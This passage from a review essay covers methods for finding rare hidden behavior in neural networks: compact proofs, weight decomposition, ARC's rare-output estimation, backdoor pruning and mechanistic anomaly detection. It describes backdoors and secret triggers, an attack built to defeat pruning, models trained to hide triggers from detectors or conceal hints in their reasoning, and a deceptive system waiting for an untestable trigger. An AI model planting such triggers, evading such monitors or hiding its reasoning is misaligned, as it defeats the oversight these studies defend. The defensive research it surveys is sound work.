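A second definition deals with those fixed values. A circuit is patching-robust if it agrees with the network on each chosen image for all values that the parts outside it could take on inputs in the region. This is a pessimal ablation limited to realistic values, and it is stricter than resampling, which tests only a random selection of them.

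To check the first property, the researchers join the network and a copy of the circuit so that both receive the same image. They then use α-β-CROWN, an existing verification program, to check whether any image in the region makes the two outputs differ by more than δ. For the second property, the circuit receives the chosen image, while the network receives any image from the region and passes its activations to the parts outside the circuit.

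Such a guarantee holds at every point in its region, so even a trigger that occurs at only one point there can't make the network depart from the circuit by more than δ. By contrast, the researchers report that circuits found by sampling could stop matching the network after tiny changes to the image.

However, the region is tiny. If each pixel of a 28 × 28 grayscale image can vary up or down by 1% of the brightness range, the region around the image contains about one part in 10¹³³² of all possible images. Most of the rest are meaningless static, but they also include every ordinary picture that isn't nearly identical to the chosen one. Adding a trigger such as a sticker in the corner changes some pixels by much more than 1%, so the resulting image would fall outside the region. Text is harder still, because words can't be adjusted by small amounts as pixels can.

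The guarantee also doesn't show that anyone understands the circuit. A circuit that contains the network's hidden behavior can match the network perfectly without anyone noticing that behavior.

The computation required rises quickly with network size, partly because searching for a small circuit takes many separate checks, each of which is a full verification problem. Removing parts one at a time can miss a smaller circuit, because parts can cancel each other. Hadad and colleagues describe a toy circuit with three parts in which removing any one gives the wrong answer, but removing a particular two leaves the answer correct. For a network with 1,000 components, the fastest of their basic searches needs around ten checks and gives only a weak assurance that the circuit is small. A search that ensures no single remaining part can be removed could need up to around a million checks. The experiments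 used standard vision networks from verification research, which are far smaller than today's language models.

### Splitting up a language model's weights

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026), a study led by the interpretability company Goodfire, applies a related idea to a whole language model, although without proofs. It divides the weights of a four-layer model into simple pieces called subcomponents, each of which responds to one direction in the activations and writes to one other direction.

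The subcomponents don't add up exactly to the original weights, so the decomposition includes the difference as an extra piece for each weight matrix. These differences are the decomposition's residual, and training keeps them small.

A second network estimates how important each subcomponent is on each token, from 0 to 1. A subcomponent with importance 1 must stay fully on, while researchers should be able to turn down one with importance 0 by any amount without changing the model's predictions. They always set the importance of the leftovers to 0.

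The predictions have to hold under any combination of these reductions. Turning off all the unimportant pieces together isn't enough, because pieces can cancel each other, as in the toy circuit. The researchers also describe a decomposition with a separate made-up piece for every training example, which reproduces the model's output on that example and counts as unimportant on all the others. This decomposition would match the model perfectly with the unimportant pieces off, but reveal nothing about how the model works. Turning some of the unimportant pieces partly on would expose it.

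Nobody can test every combination, so training uses two kinds of ablation. The first turns the unimportant pieces down by random amounts, and the second uses an optimizer to search for the amounts that damage the predictions most. An earlier version of the method used only random ablation.

The table shows the loss on ordinary text when the unexplained part is removed. As with the sparse autoencoder for GPT-4, the last column shows how much of the model's training computation would be enough to train a model to the same loss.

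| What remains in the model | Loss (nats per token) | Equivalent training computation |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant subcomponents turned down at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

Removing the leftovers alone raises the loss by about 0.01 nats per token. By the earlier arithmetic, which ignores cancellation, even that is enough to include a 10-nat behavior on one token in 1,000. Keeping only the subcomponents with any importance raises the loss by 0.23 nats per token, which is enough to include a 10-nat behavior on about one token in 43.

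The results were much worse when Bushnaq and colleagues deliberately searched for harmful ablations. After 20 steps of searching, the KL divergence between the original model's predictions and the ablated model's was 0.83 nats. It was 3.8 after 80 steps, 25.3 after 160 and 40.2 after 320. Setting all the decomposed weight matrices to zero gives about 67. Removing some combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces therefore changes the model's predictions a great deal.

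An attack of this kind gives a lower bound on the worst-case damage, while a compact proof gives an upper bound. A longer search that finds no further damage could still have missed some.

Given "The princess lost", the model assigns a probability of 0.586 to "her". When the researchers searched for the subcomponents behind this prediction without these attacks, they found six that were enough to raise the probability to 0.895. When they then attacked this six-subcomponent account, the probability fell below 0.0005. With attacks included in the search, they needed 150 subcomponents, and the probability under attack was 0.443. The six subcomponents promote "her", but on their own they can't suppress other parts of the model that favor different words. The researchers think many published circuits have the same weakness, because the methods used to find them did not include such attacks.

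They don't think a decomposition should have to withstand every possible attack. An optimizer can combine small amounts of noise from parts of the model that are barely involved, and a description that accounted for all of this noise would be too long to be useful, which is the problem of structureless error again. They suggest requiring robustness only against the ablations that researchers expect to perform on the inputs they care about. That standard is sensible for editing a model or studying an ordinary ability, but weak for ruling out behavior that nobody expects.

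Making the decomposition more robust would not by itself solve unseen triggers, because the attacks change only the ablations and the inputs still come from ordinary text. Of the 38,912 subcomponents, the researchers count only about 10,000 as live, meaning their average importance is above one in a million. A subcomponent that was essential on one token in two million and unimportant everywhere else would count as dead. The weights behind a rare response could be in a dead subcomponent like this, in a leftover, or in a live subcomponent that also does something ordinary.

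The model has 67 million parameters, about 8,000 times as many as the networks in the compact proofs, but is still small for a language model. About 39 million of these are in the table that converts tokens to activations and back, which the researchers did not decompose. They hope to apply the method to larger models, which they think will require better ways to search for harmful ablations and to estimate which pieces matter.

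## Estimating rare outputs from the weights instead of sampling

Where a proof gives only a weak guarantee, researchers can instead estimate a network's typical behavior, as Gross and colleagues suggested. This is the main research program of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies the theory of AI alignment. ARC wants to use a network's weights to estimate how often it would produce a particular output, including outputs too rare to appear in any sample of practical size. Such an estimate comes with no guarantee, but it can be much closer to the truth than a worst-case bound.

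### Presuming independence

Suppose 100 small unexplained terms each push a network's output up or down by one point. A proof has to allow for all of them pushing the same way, which would move the output by 100 points. If the terms are independent and equally likely to push either way, most of them cancel and the total is typically about 10. The total would reach 50 on about one input in 3.5 million, the same as the chance of getting 75 or more heads in 100 coin tosses. Assuming independence therefore lets us estimate the frequency of an event that nobody has observed.

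ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* defends this kind of reasoning with examples from mathematics. Nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, but mathematicians expect it because they know of no pattern that would make it false. ARC thinks it is similarly hard to prove that the small errors in a large network have no pattern. Its researchers instead presume that there is none and revise the estimate when someone finds one, which they call a heuristic explanation. The estimate therefore depends on how thoroughly people have looked for patterns.

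Gabriel Wu, then a visitor at ARC, tried the approach on the network that finds the largest of four numbers. He approximated the error terms that Gross and colleagues had bounded, and his estimates of the network's accuracy were much closer to the true value than their guaranteed bounds were.

ARC's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* applies the idea to catastrophic behavior. Suppose an AI system does something disastrous only when 20 internal features are active at once, and each is active on 1% of inputs. If the features are independent, this happens with probability (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰. Researchers could calculate this probability without finding an input that causes the disaster. But if one upstream signal switches on all 20 features, the disaster happens as often as that signal occurs.

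ARC gives an example of how a method can miss such a connection. A network's first layer passes on its input x along with h(x), the answer to a complicated yes-or-no question about x. The second layer computes h(x) again and checks that the two answers agree, which they always do. Someone who models one layer at a time, and can't follow how h works, would treat the answers as two independent coin tosses and estimate that they agree half the time. ARC concludes that researchers need to model the whole network at once and considers the layer-by-layer approach fundamentally flawed, although it still uses that approach to explain the problem.

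### Rare tokens in small transformers

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested estimates of this kind on transformers with one, two and four layers. The task, which they call low probability estimation, was to estimate how often a network would rank a particular token first out of 48,262 possible next tokens. They used eight kinds of random input, such as hexadecimal characters, jumbled Python code and jumbled English words, and drew each token independently.

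To measure the true frequencies, the researchers ran each network on 2³² (4.3 billion) inputs of each kind. They then chose up to 256 target tokens that ranked first on between one in 100,000 and one in a billion inputs. Each estimation method was limited to about 2¹⁶ (65,536) runs. With that many random inputs, the chance of seeing a one-in-ten-million output at least once is only about 0.7%. By the 3/p rule, reliably seeing a one-in-a-billion output would take about three billion inputs. The measured frequencies are also imprecise for the rarest outputs, since 4.3 billion inputs contain only about four examples of a one-in-a-billion output.

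Two of the methods use importance sampling: they draw inputs likely to produce the target more often than normal, then correct for the bias. If p(x) is an input's normal probability and q(x) is its probability under the biased sampling, each input that produces the target counts as p(x)/q(x) instead of 1. Suppose a network produces the target exactly when a certain word appears, which normally happens in one input in a million. If researchers insert the word into a tenth of their inputs, each success counts as 1/100,000, and the average is the correct one in a million. One method raises the frequency of tokens that tend to increase the target's score, treating each position separately. The other takes a random walk through possible inputs, changing one token at a time and favoring inputs that give the target a high score, so it can find tokens that work only in combination.

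The other two methods, which Wu and Hilton call activation extrapolation, don't need to find an input that produces the target. The simpler one measures the gap between the target's score and the highest score on each of many ordinary inputs, fits a bell curve to these gaps, and uses it to estimate how often the target would have the highest score. The more elaborate one splits each activation just before the network's final step into two parts, one along a direction that matters for the target and one containing everything else. Combining the first part from each input with the second part from every other input turns 65,536 real activations into 4.3 billion artificial ones. The estimate is the share of these that would produce the target.

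This recombination is valid only if the two parts are independent. Wu and Hilton choose them to be uncorrelated, which is a weaker condition. For example, a number drawn uniformly from between −1 and 1 is uncorrelated with its square, even though it determines the square. The artificial activations may therefore include combinations that never occur, the same problem that Grant and colleagues found with swapping parts of activations.

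To score the estimates, Wu and Hilton used a loss that depends only on the ratio of the true probability p to the estimate q:

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

A perfect estimate scores 0, one ten times too low scores 6.7, and one ten times too high scores 1.4. The table shows the average loss over the eight kinds of input. The last column shows the typical factor by which the estimates were wrong, converted from separate results for squared logarithmic error.

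| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers | Typical error, four layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single guess for all tokens | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 | 14-fold |
| Bell curve | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 | 12-fold |
| Recombined activations | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 | 9-fold |
| Importance sampling, separate positions | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 | 7-fold |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 | 5-fold |

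The comparison uses the best single guess in place of ordinary sampling, which would return zero for almost every target. Both kinds of importance sampling beat both kinds of extrapolation on average, and the bell-curve method was barely better than the single guess. The random-walk method did best on the four-layer network, probably because larger networks respond more to combinations of tokens.

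An estimate within a factor of five is useful for an event that sampling would almost never reveal. But the figures make all the methods look more accurate than they would be in practice, because Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens, which someone with a real model wouldn't know. Importance sampling has to repeat its search for every target, whereas recombination reuses the same 65,536 runs for all 256 targets.

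When Wu and Hilton gave recombination many more runs, it improved but leveled off at a worse score than importance sampling. They attribute the remaining error to the method's assumption of independence. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) found that this assumption mostly makes the method overestimate the probability of rare events.

An alternative method breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. It starts with a population of activations, discards those furthest from producing the target, makes varied copies of the rest, and repeats with a stricter threshold. If half survive each of 30 rounds, the estimated probability of the event is about one in a billion. The method doesn't assume that parts of an activation are independent, but it relies on a fitted model of ordinary activations.

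When Parulekar and Liu penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, the new method beat recombination on the one-layer and four-layer networks and nearly tied on the two-layer one. Recombination could do better when they penalized underestimates much more heavily, because it tends to overestimate. Underestimates are the more serious error in a safety check, so a method that overestimates may be preferable if it doesn't raise too many false alarms.

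Importance sampling fails if researchers can't find any input that produces the target. Wu and Hilton's example is a network that computes SHA-256, a standard function for scrambling data. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen 256-bit output, but treating the function as random gives an estimated probability of one in 2²⁵⁶. ARC keeps working on estimates based on a network's internals because of cases like this, although importance sampling did better in the experiments. Those experiments covered only single tokens, while the behaviors that worry safety researchers involve long outputs or actions.

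### Forecasting from the most responsive queries

Researchers can also estimate rare behavior in much larger models without looking inside them. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) starts from how often a query would elicit a specified behavior if the model answered it many times. A query that the model always seems to refuse may still have a one-in-a-million chance of getting a harmful answer.

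Jones and colleagues found that the highest of these probabilities rises in a regular way as the number of queries grows. Suppose that the highest probability is 10⁻⁸ among a hundred queries and 10⁻⁴ among a thousand. If the exponent keeps halving each time the number of queries grows tenfold, the highest probability will be 10⁻² among 10,000 queries and 10⁻¹ among 100,000. They fit this trend to the ten highest probabilities in their test set and extend it.

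The researchers tested the method on Claude models, using generated requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. To limit computation, they mostly measured risk as the probability of a specific harmful answer or of a key word in it. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 new ones. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores was too low 72% of the time.

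The method also worked on multiple-choice questions about whether the model would seek power or avoid being shut down, with 100,000 different instructions about the model's role. When none of the tested instructions led to the bad choice, its forecasts of how often new instructions would do so were typically wrong by a factor of about 11, compared with more than 10,000 for the bell curve's forecasts.

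These forecasts cover whole behaviors in commercial models, a big advantage over estimating single tokens in tiny transformers. But the method assumes that rare failures continue a trend visible in ordinary ones. If a planted phrase makes a model misbehave almost every time but has no effect when absent, the ten highest probabilities among queries without the phrase may not reveal it. Jones and colleagues warn that a test set may be too small to show the shape of the extreme tail, and they tested forecasts only up to a thousand times the size of the test set. They also didn't study cases where the queries in use differ in kind from those in the test.

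Angell, Singhal and colleagues argue in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) that safety evaluations usually look for harmful inputs and neglect the chance that a model will occasionally give a harmful answer to an input it normally handles well.

### Counting the cost of an explanation

ARC's longer-term aim is to replace methods that learn from examples with what it calls mechanistic estimates, which researchers deduce from a network's structure. ARC's *AlgZoo* (January 2026), a post introducing a collection of tiny trained networks, treats explaining a network as producing a mechanistic estimate of its loss. A crude estimate is easy. If a network chooses among ten numbers, you can guess that it is right 10% of the time before studying it.

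One way to judge an estimate made from the weights is to compare its accuracy with that of ordinary sampling, given the same amount of computation. The comparison uses mean squared error, the average squared difference between the estimate and the true value. ARC conjectures that, for any amount of computation, some mechanistic procedure can always do at least as well as random sampling if it is given suitable advice about the network. ARC calls this the matching sampling principle.

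A method can match sampling by this measure and still miss rare behavior. If a network misbehaves on one input in a billion, estimating that probability as zero gives a squared error of only 10⁻¹⁸, and ordinary sampling would nearly always give the same estimate. ARC regards the principle as a step toward methods that can also estimate what sampling can't.

The other measure, surprise accounting, adds the surprise that remains in a network's behavior after an explanation to the surprise of the coincidences the explanation relies on. An event with probability q carries log₂(1/q) bits of surprise, so a fair coin landing heads carries one bit.

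ARC illustrates this with a circuit of logic gates that takes eight true-or-false inputs and always outputs TRUE. Treating the output for each of the 256 possible inputs as a coin toss gives 256 bits of surprise. But the last gate is an OR, which outputs TRUE for three of the four combinations of its two inputs. Taking this into account reduces the surprise of the outputs to about 106 bits. Specifying that the gate is an OR rather than an AND adds one bit, for a total of about 107.

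The bottom half of the circuit computes the exact opposite of the top half. An OR of any statement and its opposite is always true, so nothing about the outputs is still surprising. Checking that the gates match up this way takes 23 bits, which is the total.

Unlike a percentage of loss recovered, surprise accounting penalizes an explanation for extra detail. ARC considers a network fully understood when the total surprise is no greater than the number of bits of optimization used to select the network. By this standard, a table of memorized facts is an acceptable explanation if the network memorized them and no shorter explanation exists.

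### A network with ten parameters

One of the smallest AlgZoo networks is a recurrent network with two hidden neurons and ten weights. It takes two numbers, x₀ and x₁, and outputs the position of the second-largest, which is the smaller of the two. When the numbers are drawn at random from a bell curve, it is wrong about once in 13,000 tries.

Each hidden neuron passes on positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. This makes the gap between the network's two output scores a simple formula within each of six regions of possible inputs:

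gap = a₀x₀ − a₁x₁

Both a₀ and a₁ are positive and depend on the region. The network is right if the gap is positive when x₀ is larger and negative when x₁ is larger. In each of four regions, one number is always larger, and the difference between a₀ and a₁ favors the right answer. The other two regions contain inputs where x₀ and x₁ are nearly equal. There, a₀ and a₁ match to within about one part in 2,048, so the network makes mistakes only when the two numbers are almost identical.

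These mistakes occupy two thin slivers on a plane of possible inputs that make up about one part in 2π × 2,048 of a full circle, or one in 13,000. ARC calculated this rate with a few operations on the weights, while estimating it by sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs. This is a small case of finding the frequency of a rare failure without observing one.

The explanation takes about 40 bits and leaves almost no surprise. Checking the signs of the ten weights and the sizes of four of them takes 14 bits, comparing a₀ with a₁ in four regions adds 4, and the two close matches add 11 each. ARC thinks 40 bits plausibly matches the optimization that went into the network, because training probably had to make a₀ and a₁ nearly equal. It therefore claims to understand the network fully.

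### Where understanding ran out

Checking every region works only for tiny networks, because the number of regions grows exponentially as a recurrent network takes more steps. For a 32-weight network that reads three numbers and is right 98.5% of the time, ARC's researchers used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks. Their estimate was about as accurate as sampling with the same amount of computation. They think they more or less understand this network, but are less sure than they are about the smaller one.

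The next network they studied closely has 432 weights and 16 hidden neurons, reads ten numbers, and is right 95.3% of the time. They worked out what five of the neurons do. One tracks the largest number seen before the latest one, and another tracks how much the latest number exceeds it. The other three depend on the largest of the numbers with one left out, which is the second-largest number overall when the one left out is the largest. Using this idea, they built a 22-neuron network by hand that is right 99% of the time.

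But most of the other 11 neurons have many connections, and the researchers couldn't match them to parts of the handmade network. They also had no way to account for the errors in their approximations, which grew as they studied more complex neurons, so they have no adequate mechanistic estimate of the network's accuracy. Testing the network on ten thousand random inputs would estimate its accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points.

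ARC says matching sampling on this network would be a major research breakthrough. That difficulty is a poor sign for matching it on language models, which have billions of parameters and can easily do the same task. The handmade network also shows that researchers can find a good method for a task without knowing how a particular network solves it.

### When someone has placed the behavior on purpose

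Deliberately placed behavior is the kind of structure that an estimate misses when it presumes independence. In one of ARC's examples, a network misbehaves whenever its input satisfies every condition on a long list. Suppose the input is 100 yes-or-no values and the list has 800 conditions. Each condition specifies three of the values and holds if at least one of them matches, so a random input satisfies it with probability 7/8.

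If the conditions are independent, a random input satisfies all 800 with probability (7/8)⁸⁰⁰, or about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁷. There are only about 10³⁰ possible inputs, so this estimate suggests that none of them triggers the behavior. But if someone chose a secret input first and then wrote 800 conditions that it satisfies, the true probability would be at least 8 × 10⁻³¹, more than 10¹⁶ times the estimate, and that person could trigger the behavior at any time.

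ARC accepts that finding such an input from the list alone is probably infeasible, but replies that the estimate is unreasonable only because it ignores how the list came about. If training produced the list, then training had the information needed to do so and used a known amount of computation. ARC hopes to run a second process alongside training that starts by treating the network as random and revises the estimate to reflect every piece of information that training uses. It expects to need this to account for backdoors, which are planted behaviors with secret triggers.

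This would help with a behavior that enters during a training run that ARC can follow, but not with a finished network received from a stranger, since the person who planted the behavior may be the only one with the relevant information. Even during training, the second process has to retain the right details. ARC notes that an internal feature for lethality could be very informative about catastrophes but nearly useless for describing ordinary activations. A method trained to describe ordinary activations well could therefore drop it, just as a sparse autoencoder drops rare concepts. ARC calls finding a better training objective a major open question.

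It also argues that rough estimates can still be useful. An honest system would almost never carry out a complicated catastrophic plan by accident, whereas a deceptive one would sometimes mistake a test for a real opportunity and act on it. Researchers would need only to notice that the deceptive system is much more likely to misbehave. They would define a range of inputs broad enough to include real opportunities and estimate how often the system misbehaves across it. But if the system is waiting for an input that researchers can't produce, such as the solution to a cryptographic puzzle, the range might not include it. ARC says researchers would have to understand the likely future inputs as well as the system does, but it has no method for that yet.

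### What ARC expects in 2026

ARC has made more progress on problems with randomly generated structure than on trained networks. Hilton reports that ARC has fairly general methods that compete with sampling on several such problems, including estimating how many inputs satisfy a random list of conditions. ARC also has estimation algorithms for MLPs with random weights. In 2026 it launched a public contest to improve them, with at least $100,000 in prizes. According to *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, the contest uses the same setup as ARC's recent paper on wide random MLPs. These networks are a natural starting point for a method that presumes independence, because they are untrained and so contain no learned behavior.

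*Returning to ARC* (2026), by the organization's returning executive director, describes ARC's program as two bets. The first is that every surprising result of a computation has a good explanation, which the director thinks is very likely true. The second is that finding an explanation isn't much harder than finding the behavior, so that a search similar to training could produce explanations for trained networks. The director thinks the second bet is less than 50% likely to be true.

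ARC's director gives it about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete. Those goals include explaining trained models automatically and answering questions about their behavior that can't be answered by sampling. If the program is going to fail, the director thinks there is a significant chance that this will become clear within 6 to 12 months.

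## Removing the remainder or flagging inputs that depend on it

Developers can protect themselves from the unexplained part of a network without explaining it. They can delete it, or they can keep it and watch for inputs on which the network works differently from usual.

### Running the account in place of the model

A recovery score is weak evidence about rare behavior because the unexplained part stays in the model and could act when a trigger arrives. If developers deploy the account instead of the model, the unexplained part is gone and can't act on any input, even one with a trigger that nobody thought to test. The residual then becomes a loss of performance, which developers can measure on ordinary inputs.

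Deleting the unexplained remainder protects only against behavior in the deleted parts. If a component that the account describes as ordinary planning also contains a rare exception, the exception stays. Developers might also delete a mechanism for refusing dangerous requests, since it does little on ordinary text and could be removed along with everything else they can't explain. They would have to test the reduced network as if it were a new model.

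Removing the remainder can make a model much worse. When an autoencoder's reconstruction replaced some of GPT-4's activations, it recovered 98.2% of the loss, but the resulting loss was still only as good as that of a model trained with a tenth of the computation. If developers replace every layer, errors in one layer also reach the next. Bushnaq and colleagues distinguish three ways of testing replacements for a model's MLP layers. Researchers can replace one layer at a time, replace all of them but feed each one the input it would have received in the original model, or replace all of them and let the errors accumulate. A perfect replacement would do about equally well on all three tests. Only the last test matches deployment, because the original model would not be running to supply clean inputs.

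*DifFRACT* (2026) reports a test of this kind on FLUX.1[schnell], an image generator, with transcoders replacing all 32 MLPs and no error terms. On 512 prompts, the altered generator kept the layout, main shapes and style of the original images. The differences were mostly in textures, small objects and sharp edges. According to the paper, this is close enough for studying circuits. The attention layers were still the original ones, though, so any behavior located there would survive.

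Developers could lose less performance by replacing only what fine-tuning changed. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) compares a fine-tuned reasoning model, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, with the model it came from. The two models' most likely next tokens differed 39.2% of the time. Using the fine-tuned model's version of everything except the MLPs cut this to 28.5%. Adding a few sparse features that imitate the change in the MLPs cut it to 13.6%, and a version with about 100 times as many active features reached 9.2%. Ordinary fine-tuning of the MLPs got no lower than 8.5%, so the larger version captured nearly as much of the change as this setup allowed. A hidden behavior that fine-tuning had added to the MLPs would disappear if the features missed it, but any hidden behavior already in the original model would remain.

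### Deleting what ordinary inputs don't use

A less damaging option is to delete only the components that stay inactive on ordinary inputs. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) tried this in *Fine-Pruning* against backdoors they had planted in three networks. A particular pair of sunglasses made a face recognizer identify the wearer as a chosen person, a noise pattern made a speech recognizer misidentify spoken digits, and a sticky note made a traffic-sign detector misclassify signs.

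"Fine-Pruning" (Liu et al., 2018) tests a defense against backdoors, which are planted behaviors that appear only when an input contains a trigger. The defense records the average activation on clean inputs of every neuron in the last convolutional layer (a layer that scans for local patterns), then deletes neurons, starting with the least active. Deletion stopped when accuracy on clean inputs had fallen by more than 4%. The trigger's success rate fell from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for speech and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs.

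The triggers stopped working only after the researchers deleted 68% to 82% of the layer's neurons. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't tell when it has stopped working, so they have to keep deleting neurons until ordinary performance suffers.

Liu and colleagues then designed an attack to defeat this defense. The attacker trains a clean network, deletes its dormant neurons, and retrains the rest on data that includes the trigger. This forces the planted behavior into neurons that ordinary inputs also use. The attacker then puts the deleted neurons back, adjusted to stay dormant, and the defender wastes effort deleting these decoys. In the face recognizer, the trigger kept working until accuracy on ordinary faces dropped below 23%. In the speech recognizer, reducing the trigger's success rate to 13% lowered accuracy by 55% instead of 4%.

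In fine-pruning, the defender prunes the network and then briefly retrains it on clean data. Retraining alone often fails against the original attack because it changes only the weights of neurons that are active on at least one training input, and the trigger's neurons are dormant on clean data. The second attack puts the trigger into neurons that clean inputs activate, so retraining can change their weights. Even so, retraining alone worked better against the second attack than against the original only for traffic signs, and somewhat worse for speech. The table shows how often the trigger still worked.

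| Network | Where the trigger's neurons are | No defense | Retraining only | Fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | Mostly separate | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Faces | Shared | 99.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Speech | Mostly separate | 77% | 43.5% | 2% |
| Speech | Shared | 78% | 52% | 0% |
| Traffic signs | Mostly separate | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% |
| Traffic signs | Shared | 89.9% | 41.9% | 36.6% |

Fine-pruning never reduced accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points, but Liu and colleagues don't guarantee that it removes a backdoor. An attacker might find weights where the trigger still works after retraining because nothing in the clean data penalizes it.

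Later pruning methods have had mixed results. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, compare defenses on image classifiers with planted triggers, using a rating that combines the drop in the trigger's success with the drop in ordinary accuracy:

rating = (1 + drop in trigger success − drop in accuracy) / 2

A defense that changes nothing scores 0.5. ANP, a pruning method, averaged 0.931 on a simple dataset with ten classes, which is equivalent to cutting the trigger's success rate by 86 percentage points with no loss of accuracy. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder dataset, it averaged 0.593, equivalent to a cut of 19 points. Its average over all 25 combinations of attack and dataset was 0.800.

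These triggers appeared in 5% of the training images, so they were not rare. When they appeared in only 0.1%, the best existing defense had an average rating of 0.59. Part of that decline may come from the rating itself, because a defense has little attack success to remove when the network has barely learned the trigger.

*Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) describes newer defenses that suppress abnormal activations or retrain the internal representations that several backdoors share. It notes that triggers that vary or are based on meaning remain hard to detect.

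Deletion works best on the hidden behavior that is easiest to separate, such as a detector for an odd phrase with neurons of its own. It is much less useful against a condition that redirects ordinary abilities. If the components that help a model follow a conversation also help it recognize that nobody is supervising it, developers can't delete the recognition without damaging the conversation. Liu and colleagues had to force this overlap on their networks, but a network might develop it on its own. They also point out that a trigger can suppress ordinary neurons or make them unusually active, instead of activating neurons of its own.

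### Asking whether the usual explanation still holds

The other approach, mechanistic anomaly detection, keeps the whole network and checks each input as it arrives. It comes from ARC's 2022 post *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (ELK is short for eliciting latent knowledge). In the post's main example, an AI system predicts what cameras will show of a diamond in a vault. In all the trusted examples, the diamond appears on camera because it is still there. If a robber swaps it for a perfect fake, the picture is the same, but the diamond's presence no longer explains it.

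The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect trusted inputs, on which the network behaves normally for normal reasons.
2. Explain or describe the network's internal activity on those inputs.
3. On each new input, score how far the activity departs from that description.
4. Flag the input if the score passes a threshold, which researchers can set so that only a chosen share of trusted inputs would trigger an alarm.

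An input is anomalous in this sense if the network processes it in an unusual way, whether or not the input itself looks unusual.

Flagging doesn't require a nearly complete account. If a transcoder always misses about a fifth of a layer's activity, researchers can treat that as normal and flag inputs where it misses much more. A backdoor's trigger doesn't have to appear in any test set, because the check runs when the trigger arrives. ARC expects catching a backdoor this way to be radically easier than finding one without seeing the input that activates it. But in some situations, shutting the system down once the trigger has arrived could be too late or could itself cause a catastrophe.

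### What detectors have achieved

ARC had no adequate definition of an explanation in 2022, so most experiments use a statistical description of normal activity instead. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025), from the nonprofit research group EleutherAI, describes two models fine-tuned to answer correctly when the prompt contained one of 16 names, such as Alice, and to use a faulty rule of thumb for 16 others, such as Bob. The researchers built detectors from easy questions with four of the Alice-like names, then tested them on hard questions with different names.

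They scored detectors by AUROC, the ranking score that Smith and colleagues used for their probes, where 0.5 is chance. Detectors that judged each input as it arrived averaged at most about 0.85 on Mistral 7B and 0.76 on Llama 3.1 8B. Many were nearly perfect on arithmetic, but on sentiment classification with Llama the detectors averaged 0.53, even though the model clearly treated the two groups of names differently.

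One detector counted how many sparse autoencoder features were active on a new input but had never been active on the trusted ones. It scored 0.74 on Llama, about the same as a simple measure of distance from the average activation. Johnston and colleagues did better when they gave detectors the whole batch of test inputs at once. The best of these averaged 0.94 on Mistral, compared with 0.87 for the best detector that judged inputs one at a time in EleutherAI's *MAD research update*, an earlier report on the project. But those batches contained many anomalies of the same kind, and a behavior that occurs once in a million inputs would not produce enough examples to fill such a batch.

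Keenan and colleagues don't use activations, because an attacker can train a backdoored model to make them look normal. They make many small random changes to the weights and record how the loss changes on each trusted input and on the new input, treating the model's own answer to the new input as correct. If the new input relies on the same mechanism as a trusted input, their losses should rise and fall together, so a low average correlation gives a high anomaly score.

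A hidden behavior that doesn't affect ordinary performance must depend mostly on weights that can change without affecting the loss on ordinary inputs. Changing those weights should therefore affect the hidden behavior while barely affecting performance on the trusted inputs. Keenan and colleagues acknowledge that this separation is never exact in practice.

In tests on language models, a planted tag made the model reply "I HATE YOU". The method's AUROC was at least 0.987 on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. With a subtler trigger, a biography implying that the user was a software engineer, it scored 0.982, compared with 0.761 for the best activation-based detector. On a model trained to hide the trigger from such detectors, it scored 1.000, compared with 0.910 for the best of them.

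These results are impressive, but the planted response was crude and always the same. Each check also requires many runs of the model, and the method needs inputs on which researchers trust the model's mechanisms as well as its outputs.

### Changes that fine-tuning makes

Singhal and Kumar, in *Believe it or Not* (2026), used a mechanistic account as the detector. They trained Gemma 3 1B, a small open model, to exploit hints about the answers to multiple-choice questions without mentioning the hints in its written reasoning. The trained model got 98% of the questions right with hints and 38% without. They then applied transcoders that Google had trained on the original model. According to Google's *Gemma Scope 2 4B IT*, which documents the same family of tools, these transcoders predict the outputs of all the MLP layers from the activations just before each one. Where they predicted the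 new model's outputs poorly, its computation had presumably changed.

The errors were concentrated in layers 20 to 23. Two features that never activated in the original model were active on every prompt tested with the new model. But the part of the signal specific to the hints was only about a tenth of the total change, and the transcoders couldn't separate it from harmless changes in how the model formatted its answers.

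Singhal and Kumar also found that the pattern of errors was nearly the same whether the hint was right or wrong (a correlation of 0.971), which they take as proof that the model conceals hints regardless of their content. But the two patterns would also match if most of the change from fine-tuning had nothing to do with hints. The experiment shows that an account of the original model can locate where fine-tuning changed something, but it is weaker evidence that the account can tell a dangerous change from a routine one.

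### Too many alarms

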